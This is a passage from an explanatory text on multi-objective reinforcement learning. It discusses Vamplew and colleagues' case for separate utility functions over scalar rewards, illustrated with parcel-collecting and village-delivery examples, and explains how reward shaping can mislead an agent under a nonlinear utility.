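The fourth parcel then lowers the utility, but an ordinary agent rewarded for each parcel would keep collecting. A designer could get the same behaviour as with the separate utility by using a scalar reward of 1 for each of the first three parcels and −1 for each later one, as long as the state includes the number collected. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the reward can work here. They see the main advantage of a separate utility as being able to learn policies for many targets at once and let the user choose. That advantage matters less when the target is already known, but the utility may still be easier to specify than a reward that changes with the running total.

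Vamplew and colleagues also warn about shaping rewards, the extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. Under a linear utility, a designer can choose them so that they add the same amount to every policy's return and don't change which policy is best. This can fail with a nonlinear utility. Suppose shaping adds 1 to the north village's total every day, whatever the robot does. One delivery to each village then appears to give (2,1), while two deliveries to the south appear to give (1,2). Both appear to have a utility of 1, but their true utilities are 1 and 0. They suggest that the agent may need to keep the shaping reward as a separate component to evaluate the true utility.
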